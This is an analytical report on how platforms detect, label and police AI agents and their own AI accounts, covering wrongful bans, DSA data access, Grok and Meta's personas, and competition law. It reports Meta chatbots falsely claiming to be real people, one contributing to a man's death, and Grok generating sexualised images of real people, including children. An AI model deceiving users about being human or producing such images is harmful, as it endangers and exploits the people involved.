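### Why outside agents don't identify themselves

A site can block an agent by name if the agent identifies itself. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots and sent their seven agents back to the test site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots, so Wang and colleagues think Cloudflare recognised it because it identified itself. The paid versions offer more controls but, according to Fayolle and colleagues, rely on the same detection technology.

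An agent that doesn't identify itself risks an accusation of deceit like the one Amazon made against Comet. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to leave if Amazon asks.

In the earlier example, if the shop blocks every labelled agent, none of the 30,000 legitimate sessions gets through with a label, but 21,000 get through without one. A maker who cares about its customers will therefore leave the label off, even if it would prefer to be honest.

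The shop also loses by not admitting agents that identify themselves. If it admitted them, their 30,000 sessions would no longer need to go through the detector, which would then flag 22,750 sessions instead of 31,750. The share of flagged sessions that are malicious would rise from 57% to 79%, so the fraud team would waste much less time. This only works if thieves can't copy the label, which agent credentials are meant to prevent.

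A shop with no agent of its own has a fairly strong reason to admit agents on reasonable conditions if they identify themselves. A shop that competes with those agents may prefer that they stay unlabelled, since unlabelled agents look like fraud and are easy to refuse on security grounds. An agent's maker can't tell which kind of shop it is dealing with until it has labelled its agent.

Even an agent that stays silent can be recognised by its behaviour. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls and timing of 14 AI models as they looked up information on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. A program could often identify the model from these records. Its F1 score ranged from 0.45 for the least recognisable model to 0.96 for the most, compared with about 0.07 for guessing.

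That result held while every model used the same harness, the software that connects a model to a browser. On a harness it hadn't trained on, the program did little better than guessing, but training on both harnesses brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The program was much worse at detecting models that were not in its training data. The researchers worried that attackers could pick a trick known to work on a particular model.

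A platform could use the same method to slow down or refuse one competitor's agent and let the others through, even if none of the agents carried a label. There is no public evidence that any platform does this, but outsiders would probably not notice if one did.

### Wrongful bans

Most public evidence about mistakes in automated enforcement concerns accounts that platforms banned for fraud or abuse. Few of these cases depended on whether the account was a bot, but they still show what happens after a system misclassifies a person.

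Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram, with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case, based on New York Times reporting. Also in March, Meta announced that AI would handle more account bans and appeals. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

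Meta answered that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools were responsible for the five bans the Times had asked about. The claim may well be true, but Meta didn't say how many mistakes its staff make, so the 13% figure doesn't show how many the new tools make. If staff got one ban in ten wrong, the new tools would get about one in 11 or 12 wrong. If "fewer mistakes" refers to a rate, the total could still rise, since a system that makes 20% more decisions at a 13% lower error rate makes about 4% more mistakes.

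Some cases are less clear than Hanson's. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts, so a detector may have correctly flagged a problem that Meta then blamed on the wrong person. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, but Meta restored the accounts only after the Times got involved.

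*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 Meta restricted the American protest coalition No Kings, a Senate candidate in Florida and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula. Each time, Meta blamed errors in its systems. Well-known users and those who reach a reporter probably get their accounts back more often than others. In 2025, over 500 people complained to the BBC about banned accounts, and Meta frequently reversed the bans the BBC raised with it, according to a BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline.

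Even the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, raised "due process concerns" in June 2026 about how Meta bans accounts (Bell, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, 2026; MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026).

Wider figures come from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which lets people contest a platform's moderation decisions. In the Act's first two years, people contested 165 million decisions and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). Those figures cover all kinds of moderation, including removed posts. The reversal rate is also not the error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and some people never learn of the penalty.

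A user who loses the platform's own appeal can go to an outside body certified under the DSA. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Euronews, 2026). Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases about account bans.

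Without the content, Appeals Centre Europe can't tell whether a ban was right, so it decided many cases for the user by default, as RTÉ reported of its Irish cases. These rulings are not evidence that the bans were wrong. The centre says platforms are "unable or unwilling" to share the material. Some may really be unable, since the law tightly restricts who may pass on child abuse images. The centre's start-up money came from a trust connected with Meta's Oversight Board, though the centre says it is independent.

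The centre also reviewed 1,400 cases in which platforms had left up posts that users reported as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. Platforms can be too harsh and too lenient at the same time, just as the shop in the example stops thousands of people and still lets in 2,000 malicious bots.

A shopper whose agent keeps failing at a marketplace can't take the dispute to the centre, because none of the six services it covers is a shop.

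### What outsiders may inspect

Outsiders can read a platform's written rules, but the rules don't show how often the platform enforces them or against whom. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected 2,518 web pages from 40 popular social media platforms and found that just over two-thirds of the platforms explain how they govern content made with AI.

Outsiders can also test enforcement by running bots themselves. In 2024 researchers at the University of Notre Dame tried this on eight social networks, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, and published a harmless test post on every one. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the result is mostly of historical interest. Such a test can show that bots get through, but not how many harmless accounts a platform stops or whether it exempts its own accounts.

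Answering those questions requires the platform's data, and access to it has shrunk. X, then called Twitter, ended its free API for academic researchers in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers used to follow public posts. Boutopoulou (2026), who was lead author on a British taskforce's report about the problem, describes this history in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. The report concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, according to Gardener (2026) in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

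The EU has gone furthest in giving researchers a legal right to data. Article 40 of the DSA applies to very large platforms and search engines, meaning those that about 10% or more of the EU's population use every month. The list includes services run by Meta, X and Google, and the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Companies that break the Act risk fines of up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

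Article 40 offers two kinds of access. Article 40(12) covers data that is already public, such as posts, and researchers apply for it directly to the platform. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only what they need to study systemic risks (European Commission, 2025). Article 40(4) covers internal data, and a national regulator must vet the researcher first. In its guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants to check before applying whether public data would be enough.

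Only the internal route could give researchers access to a detector's scores, thresholds and error rates. It opened on October 29, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, and were still assessing them. The route had therefore not yet produced any evidence about how platforms police bots, though seven months is not long for a new procedure that involves several regulators and a lot of personal data.

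On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the rule on public data and two other DSA rules. It was the Commission's first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the three breaches. X's terms barred researchers from scraping public information, and its procedure for official access put further obstacles in their way. Its archive of advertisements was unreliable and hard to search. The Commission also found the blue checkmark, which X sells, deceptive because it exposed users to impersonation and scams. The checkmark had been one of the few signs ordinary users had that an account was genuine.

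X's ban on scraping resembles the bans in Amazon's and eBay's terms, and X could offer similar reasons. But a platform that bans outsiders from collecting its public data also prevents them from counting its bots.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised to screen researchers' applications faster, charge nothing for access and stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. A month earlier, the board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because it found the audit measures weak. The Commission still accepted the plan, after clarifying several points that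 X has to take into account.

X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to join the case on X's side (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission told reporters it was ready to defend the fine (AFP, 2026, *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine*).

Even if X loses, Article 40 is not well suited to studying how platforms police agents. Researchers may use it to study systemic risks, which the Act defines mainly as illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and children. A study of wrongful bans could qualify, because a ban can restrict free expression. Researchers would find it harder to justify studying whether a marketplace stops rival shopping agents more often than it should. Applicants must also be independent of commercial interests, so the companies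 with the most interest in the answer can't apply. That condition is sensible, since a rival could otherwise use a research request to learn a competitor's secrets, but it means that Perplexity could not use Article 40 to find out how Amazon's detector treats Comet.

Researchers would lose their Article 40 right to Amazon's data if Amazon overturned its designation as a very large platform. Peers reports that Amazon lost its challenge in the General Court and has appealed to the Court of Justice.

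## Social networks that run AI accounts under their own rules

A social network's own AI accounts join the same conversations as its users, who may not realise that an account is software. The harm falls mostly on those users and on advertisers who pay to reach real people. In an online shop or messaging app, by contrast, a company's own agent competes mainly with other companies' agents. Meta and X both run AI accounts on their networks and decide when an AI account has broken the rules.

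### Meta's AI profiles

In 2023 Meta released 28 AI personas with names, faces and life stories, and gave them profiles on Facebook and Instagram. One of them, Liv, claimed to be a Black, queer mother of two. Ammon News' *Meta is killing off its own AI-powered Instagram and Facebook profiles* describes two profiles labelled as managed by Meta.

Meta's 2023 AI-generated profiles drew little attention until the end of 2024, when a Meta vice-president told the Financial Times that the company expected AIs to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do. Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) reports that people who went looking for the profiles could still chat with them but couldn't block, restrict or report them. Meta removed all 28 profiles on January 3, 2025.

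Meta said that a bug had stopped people from blocking its AI personas and that it was removing the accounts to fix the bug. That is plausible, since Meta may have built these accounts differently from ordinary ones. But users do part of the enforcement themselves, by blocking and reporting accounts. If people had been unable to block spammers, Meta would have heard about it within hours, but a fault in a few of its own accounts could go unnoticed for much longer.

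Journalists also got the personas to criticise Meta. *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (Ma, 2025) describes a persona called Grandpa Brian telling CNN that Meta hoped to earn advertising revenue from older users' emotional attachment. This is weak evidence of Meta's intentions, because a chatbot can produce a plausible story about its origins whether or not it is true, and Liv had told another user that it was Italian American. Meta's own statements are better evidence, and Axios reports that Meta wanted AI characters to increase engagement.

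A Meta chatbot persona called Big sis Billie did more serious harm. Reuters reported in August 2025 that it repeatedly told Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old American with cognitive impairments, that it was a real woman, and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to get there and later died. The chat had opened with a notice that the messages were AI-generated, but the notice soon scrolled off the screen. A rule that only required a label would therefore have allowed the conversation. Meta's internal standards did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real.

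Meta's newer products are mostly assistants, not invented people. Besides Meta AI, people can now use Muse as a chatbot inside Meta's apps (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse personal AI*). By November 2026, Muse had appeared in some Instagram users' direct messages (TechRadar, *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs*). An assistant that openly identifies itself as software is much less likely to deceive anyone than Liv or Billie was.

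### Whom Meta's labelling rules affect

Since May 2024, Meta has attached an "AI info" label to posts when it detects standard technical markers of AI or the person posting discloses AI use. Instagram displayed the label more than a trillion times over 29 days in October 2024, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*. Users tapped it or took some other action about 60 million times, or roughly six times per 100,000 views. This low rate doesn't show that the label failed, because many people probably understood it without tapping.

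In May 2026 Instagram added an optional "AI creator" label for whole accounts. Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* pointed out that Meta could have made the label compulsory if it wanted to build trust. Because it is optional, it mostly identifies accounts that were already willing to disclose their use of AI.

On August 31, Meta's Instagram renamed its AI label "AI-generated profile" and began limiting the reach of profiles that feature an AI-generated person without it. Meta had good reason, since the New York Times had found hundreds of AI-generated doctors and healers promoting supplements or making health claims on social media, according to Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*. On December 2, Meta extended the policy to Facebook Pages and tightened its rules for realistic AI content, including still images.

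| Rule | What needs a label | Penalty for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram profiles, August 2026 | Profiles that feature an AI-generated person | Lost recommendations, and with them income |
| Facebook Pages, December 2026 | Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person | Limited reach |
| Content on both, December 2026 | Images, video and audio that people could mistake for real | Lost recommendations for the post, and for the whole account after repeated failures |

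Meta enforces all three rules itself. It decides whether a label is missing, reduces the account's reach and reviews its own decision if the creator objects. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right," and Hutchinson expects more false positives (*Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026). Creators check their standing through Account Status, a tool that creators in an earlier study criticised as opaque and ineffective (LSE, *Instagram's account status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory*).

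Still, these penalties are much milder than the wrongful bans on Meta's services. A creator can recover by adding the label, which doesn't reduce reach by itself, according to Mercer's *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). Creators can also ask for a review, according to Social Media Today's *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (2026).

Read literally, the profile rule would cover a Meta persona like Liv, but the penalty would hardly affect Meta's current agents. An outside AI influencer needs Instagram to recommend its posts to strangers, while Meta can put Muse directly into people's inboxes. Like Amazon with Rufus, Meta therefore gains little from exempting its own assistant.

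Meta's content rule does apply to images from its own AI tools when users post them. Meta says in its help pages that it may label images automatically if its systems detect AI. But in March 2026 the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* expressed concern about reports that Meta labels only part of what its own tools produce. If Meta fails to label one of these images and detects it later, the user can lose reach because of Meta's mistake. If automatic labels work better for Meta's tools than for rivals', people have a small reason to choose Meta's. Meta could reduce both problems by marking everything its tools make and treating rivals' standard markers the same way.

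The Board's case also shows that enforcement has depended on outside pressure. During the 2025 Israel-Iran war, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of destruction in Haifa, which got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta didn't review it. Meta disabled three linked accounts only after the Board asked about them, which also removed the page. The page had been eligible to earn money.

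The Board asked Meta to write a separate set of rules for AI content and to publish the penalties for failing to disclose it. Meta declined the first request and in May 2026 was still considering the second, according to the Board's co-chair, Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. The December announcement does outline the penalties.

Outsiders also objected in July 2026 to an Instagram tool that let users generate AI images by tagging other people's public accounts. Meta withdrew the tool within days of its launch, after a talent agency and the actors' union complained that it used people's likenesses without consent, Net Influencer reports. Meta could have prevented this before launch, since it both built the tool and wrote the rules.

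### Meta's purchase of Moltbook

On March 10, 2026, Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and talk to one another. Meta hired Moltbook's two founders and did not disclose the price, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). People run agents on their own computers, often using software called OpenClaw, and tell them to join Moltbook.

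Humans posed as AI agents on Moltbook. Soon after the network opened, researchers at the security company Wiz found that it had no reliable way to tell an agent's posts from those of a person with a script. About 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each, so a count of agents reveals little about the number of people behind them. Moltbook has since fixed the security flaws that Wiz found.

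Vishal Shah, a Meta vice-president, told staff that the Moltbook team had given agents a way to verify their identity and had tied them to human owners. Such a registry could be a useful credential for agents and help people trace those that misbehave. But Meta would run both the registry and Muse, so other companies would have to trust it to verify their agents as readily as its own.

### Grok and X's rules

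Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has its own account on X, the social network xAI acquired in 2025. Users can tag the account in a post, and Grok replies publicly. Few people would mistake Grok for a human, so the main issue in its case is what the account published.

In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok complied when users asked it to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. That figure is better read as an estimate than a minimum, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated it from a sample of Grok's images over 11 days. The group counted sexualised images that appeared to show children. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, Grok would have produced more than 200 such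 images a day.

X's rules already prohibited making or sharing sexual images of real people without their consent, including altered photographs, and had long allowed X to permanently suspend the account that first posted them. If an outside developer had run a bot that undressed people in photos on request, X would have had good reason to suspend both the bot and the people using it. But the bot was Grok, the company's own chatbot, and X's safety account announced in January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

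It was reasonable to punish the people who made the requests, and the Ninth Circuit took a related view of Perplexity's agent. But that agent acted through a customer's browser, while Grok published the images from an account that belonged to X's owner. In its announcement, X blamed users and did not explain why that account should stay up.

X could have had an innocent reason for not suspending Grok, because a platform can change its own software to stop the harm while keeping everything else the account does. With an outside bot, it can only penalize the account. X did eventually change Grok. On January 9 it let only paying subscribers request images in replies, and the following week it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people, for any user, to put them in revealing clothing.

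The delay is therefore better evidence than the missing suspension. X arguably could have switched image editing off for everyone while it worked out a safer version, but its first restriction kept the feature for paying users. X had an enforcement reason for this, since it can identify subscribers more easily, but the choice also protected revenue. X's systems had briefly suspended Grok in August 2025, apparently by mistake. Musk called it a "dumb error," and the account returned the same day. Hanson and Rodney, whose accounts Meta banned, had no comparable way to correct an error.

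Weak safeguards probably contributed too. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. This leniency fits the threshold example because most of the harm fell on other people, and those in the photographs were often not using Grok.

Regulators reacted quickly, though their investigations have been slow. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and California's attorney general opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop producing the images. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X the same month. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) published an update on the case on October 14, but The News International's *UK media watchdog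 warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) focuses on Ofcom's continuing concern about hate and terrorist material.

The European Commission opened its own case under the DSA on January 26 and had not decided it by December 3. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual reports without assessing Grok, and one of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

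X may have regarded Grok as a separate company's product. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. Grok comes in three variants, which gives X some room to argue about where its service ends. If the Commission accepted that Grok was separate, a platform could leave an AI account out of its assessment by placing it in another company under the same owner.

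French authorities have gone further, opening a criminal investigation and searching X's Paris offices in February. Le Monde reported in March that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If the allegation is true, X's owner sought to profit from a breach of X's own rules.

An EU ban on AI tools that create nude images of people without consent took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best response, because existing law already covered much of this conduct and the Commission has yet to enforce that law.

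### How AI accounts affect user numbers

A social network sells advertisers access to the same users it polices. AI accounts run by the company could distort its published user counts, but they have a larger effect on how active the network looks.

Meta reports "daily active people," an estimate of how many people use at least one of its apps each day, which averaged 3.58 billion for December 2025. Its filings define them as registered, logged-in users who visit through an app or browser. A persona like Liv presumably ran on Meta's servers, so it wouldn't count as a visitor. An outside agent that logs in to somebody's account might make that person count as active on a day they never looked at Facebook.

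Meta's estimate of fake accounts also depends on its rules. In its annual report for 2023, Meta estimated that false accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's 3.07 billion monthly users, or roughly 120 million accounts, and duplicates another 10%. It defined false accounts as personal profiles wrongly created for things like businesses and pets, plus accounts intended to break its terms, such as spam bots. An AI account that Meta runs doesn't break those terms, so it could have an invented biography and still not count as false. In 2024 Meta stopped reporting Facebook's monthly users and focused on people across all its apps, so later figures are hard to compare.

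In its last annual report before Musk's takeover, Twitter similarly estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of the daily users to whom it could show advertisements. Its staff made the estimate by reviewing a sample of accounts and using their judgment. Musk disputed the figure while trying to get out of buying the company in 2022, suggesting it was at least 20%. An estimate of fake accounts can matter a great deal even to an expert buyer with lawyers, and advertisers have far less power to demand the evidence.

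Engagement is easier to inflate than the number of users. Suppose 1,000 people each write one post a day and together leave 500 replies. The network's owner then adds an AI account that replies once to every post. Replies triple to 1,500, while the number of accounts rises by one and the false-account rate doesn't change. Real people may also stay longer to read the replies, and so see more advertisements.

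Advertisers who pay for views by people still get them, but those who pay per comment, or choose a page because it attracts a lot of discussion, may be paying for comments written by software. Outside bots cause the same problem, but the company has a reason to remove them because they make its figures less trustworthy, and it has less reason to object to its own. Meta and X know which AI accounts they run, so they could easily exclude those accounts' activity from the totals or report it separately.

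### Dating sites that ran fake profiles

The clearest American precedents for a service deceiving users with its own accounts come from online dating. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, settled with JDI Dating, an English company with 18 dating sites. People who set up a free profile soon received messages that seemed to come from others nearby, but they had to buy a membership to reply, usually for $10 to $30 a month. Many of the messages came from profiles that JDI had invented. The company also renewed memberships automatically without proper consent. It paid $616,165 and agreed not to misrepresent its profiles again.

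JDI marked its fake profiles with a small "VC" in a circle, which stood for "Virtual Cupid," but the FTC said users were unlikely to notice the label, much less understand it.

Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, used similar profiles until August 2014. Its operators created fake profiles of women to persuade men to pay for messages. The FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia settled with the operators in December 2016. The FTC's share of the judgment was $8.75 million, but because of their finances the operators had to pay only $828,500 of it, plus the same amount to the states. The case also covered poor security before a 2015 breach that exposed about 36 million accounts, so the penalty for the fake profiles alone is unclear.

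Under the FTC's general test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The dating sites clearly met this test, because users paid in the belief that a particular person wanted to meet them, and no such person existed. The offence was the deception, not using software to write messages or running accounts on one's own service. A clearly labelled AI account doesn't create that belief, even if it makes money for its owner.

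Some people knowingly choose AI company. Yu, Wu and Lan (2026), in *When Nobody Around Is Real*, studied Social.AI, a network where one human user posts to a crowd of openly artificial followers. They analysed 883 public comments and asked 20 people to keep diaries for a week. The diarists often enjoyed the attention at first, but tired of repetitive replies and constant flattery. The product may be disappointing, but its users weren't deceived about who was replying.

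The label has to remain clear when it matters, though, and keeping it clear may lose a company money. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt less supported once they knew the support came from AI. A network that earns more when people stay in conversation therefore has some reason to make the label easy to overlook, as JDI did.

Liv's "managed by Meta" label put it on the safer side of this line, though the invented biography made the profile less clear. Billie was much closer to the dating sites because it claimed to be a real woman after the AI notice had left the screen. That claim mattered to Wongbandue's decision to travel, even though Meta charged nothing for the chat. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Meta, xAI and five other companies to provide information about companion chatbots, including how they make money from engagement and what they tell users. The order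 was part of a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

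## What competition law says about rules that favour the rule-maker

The dating sites broke the law by deceiving their users, but a company that openly exempts its own agent from its rules deceives nobody, so anyone who objects to the exemption has to rely on competition law. That law applies mainly to companies with substantial market power, and even they have no general duty to follow the rules they write for others. European authorities have still punished or stopped several such exemptions, while American courts start from the view that a company may choose whom it deals with.

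### The European test for abuse

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. The European Commission, national authorities and courts apply it, usually in three steps.

An authority first defines a market and shows that the company dominates it, which roughly means that the company can set its terms without much regard for competitors or customers. Dominance is lawful, but a dominant company has a special responsibility not to distort competition, including in neighbouring markets. Dominance in messaging can therefore matter in a case about AI assistants. A shop that sells the same kettles as its competitors probably isn't dominant, so it can refuse any AI agent without breaching Article 102.

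The authority then has to show that the company's conduct departs from "competition on the merits", meaning winning customers by offering something better or cheaper, and could shut competitors out, even if none has left the market yet. Davies (2025), in *Innovation or Infringement*, a legal analysis of AI features built into large platforms, points out that conduct can be abusive even when it improves the company's product.

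The company can still defend itself by offering an objective justification. It must supply evidence that it needed to act as it did for a legitimate reason, such as safety, or that customers gained enough to outweigh the harm to competition. It must also show that no milder measure would have worked. This requirement to supply evidence matters for agents because a shopper can't find out why a login failed, but a dominant shop that blamed fraud in an abuse case would have to provide evidence of it.

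A dominant company can find it hard to justify such rules on safety grounds. Hilti, a nail gun maker, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails in its guns, arguing that those nails were unsafe. An EU court rejected the argument in 1991 because Britain had product safety laws and authorities to enforce them, Hilti had not asked those authorities to act, and it is not a dominant company's job to remove products on its own initiative because it considers them dangerous. Amazon could fairly reply that an outside agent operates inside Amazon's own store, where customers hold it responsible for fraud. That reply would be weaker if Amazon had never told the agent's maker what was wrong or how to fix it.

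EU judges have also dealt directly with organisations that regulate a market they compete in. FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies, run competitions and also decided whether anyone else could. Clubs planning a breakaway Super League challenged this power. In a passage of its 2023 judgment that Davies quotes, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, found that deciding which competitors may enter a market, and on what terms, "gives rise to a conflict of interests". The Court did not forbid the double role, but it required the approval rules to use transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria.

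Amazon's agent terms would probably not meet that standard, because they let Amazon exclude an agent at its sole discretion. But FIFA and UEFA controlled access to almost all professional football in Europe, and few online shops have comparable power.

### Google Shopping and Android Auto

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service in 13 European countries. Google put its own results in prominent boxes with pictures and text, and showed competing services as plain blue links. Its algorithms could also demote those links, but not Google's boxes, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024). A bot detector that checks outside agents but never the company's own would be similar.

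The Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024. It accepted that a dominant company doesn't necessarily break the law by treating its own products better than competitors'. Google had broken it because the characteristics of the market and the specific circumstances made its conduct discriminatory. One important circumstance was that the competing services could not effectively replace the visitors Google sent them. Davies expected this dependence to be hard to show in a similar case against Meta, because most AI assistants found their users outside WhatsApp. An agent's maker would likewise have to show that it can't do without the shop that blocks its agent.

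The Android Auto case concerned a refusal of access. In 2018, the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app that helped drivers find and reserve charging stations. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, saying that templates existed only for media and messaging apps. It later cited security and the resources needed to create a new template. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, fined Google more than €102 million, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the law.

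Under a rule from a 1998 case, a dominant company's refusal to give another company access was generally abusive only if the other company couldn't do business without that access. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that this condition doesn't apply when the dominant company has built a platform for outsiders to use and access would make an outsider's app more attractive. The Court also held that a refusal can be abusive even if the app and its competitors kept growing without access (*A refusal by an undertaking in a dominant position*, 2025).

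The Court also said Google could refuse if no suitable template existed and creating one would be technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise, it had to build one within a reasonable time, and could charge an appropriate fee that reflected the other company's needs, the actual cost of the work and Google's right to benefit from its platform. A fee like the one Meta charges chatbot makers on WhatsApp would be harder to defend under this standard if it didn't reflect these factors.

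The outcome for shopping agents depends largely on whether a company built its site "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it". A marketplace is open to outside sellers, but its customer accounts were meant for people, so a company that refuses all outside agents could argue that the older, stricter rule protects it. That argument would be much weaker for eBay, which has already given Google's shopping bot access to shoppers' carts.

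### Apple's tracking rules

The closest precedent for policing agents concerns a privacy rule, Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT). Since April 2021, ATT has required other companies' apps to ask permission before tracking iPhone or iPad users across apps and websites for advertising. Apple writes most of the permission pop-up. If the user refuses, the app can't read the device's advertising identifier, a code that lets different companies recognise the same device.

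Apple also sells personalised advertising, but it bases this on data from its own services, such as the App Store, and doesn't combine it with other companies' data. ATT defines tracking as something that happens between companies, so Apple's advertising falls outside the rule without needing an exemption, just as Amazon needed none for Rufus.

Three authorities objected to somewhat different parts of this arrangement. France's Autorité de la concurrence fined Apple €150 million on March 31, 2025, for abusing its dominance between April 2021 and July 2023. According to its *Targeted advertising*, the authority objected to how Apple went about protecting privacy, not to the aim itself.

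Consent given through Apple's pop-up did not satisfy French privacy law, so app publishers also had to show their own. Users had to refuse only once but agree twice. Apple did not initially ask for consent in its own apps, and France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, fined it for that. A later version of its software introduced a single pop-up for Apple's own advertising. Smaller publishers suffered most because they had little data of their own to use instead.

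Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, fined Apple about €98.6 million in December 2025. It called Apple's position in app distribution "super-dominant" and found the double consent request disproportionate, since Apple could have protected users equally well by letting publishers get consent in one step (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority fines Apple over 98 million euro for abuse*, 2025). The law firm Portolano describes this as an exploitative abuse, which means imposing unfair terms on business partners (*Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*). An agent's maker could bring such a complaint about a platform's terms even if it was not about to be driven out of the market.

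Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, focused on unequal treatment. Its preliminary assessment found that other companies' apps might have to show up to four consent requests in a row, while Apple's own apps showed at most two (Bundeskartellamt, 2025). Apple's wording also nudged users to agree to its own data use and refuse other companies'. The pop-up for other apps included the word "tracking" and a warning-hand symbol, while the one for Apple's apps used the phrase "personalised advertising".

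The authority closed the case in August 2026 after Apple offered commitments, without fining Apple or finding that it had broken the law. Apple must remove the hand and the word "tracking" and make the wording of the two pop-ups more similar. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) reports that publishers can use up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, instead of one or two sentences. They can also merge their own consent request with Apple's. Apple has four months from formal delivery of the decision to make the changes, which puts the deadline around mid-December 2026. An independent trustee will then monitor Apple for seven years and mediate publishers' complaints.

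### Why a protective rule can still be an abuse

Apple denies that it broke competition law. It says ATT gives users clear control over their data and that German privacy authorities agree, according to Inverardi, Ersen and Seythal (2026), in *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*. Those authorities did view ATT favourably, partly because some app publishers don't fully comply with privacy law. Apple can also argue that the difference in treatment reflects a difference in risk. People may find it harder to keep track of data that passes between unrelated companies than data that stays with Apple.

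That argument could justify stricter rules for cross-company tracking, but it doesn't justify asking users twice for the same permission, which was the French objection. The CNIL advised that ATT could collect legally valid consent after a few changes, and that "a marginal improvement" would keep its protection while removing the extra complexity. Apple therefore had a milder measure available that would have protected users just as well. The French and Italian decisions rest largely on that point, so they don't depend on proof that Apple wanted to hurt competitors or on whether its use of data is as intrusive as everyone else's.

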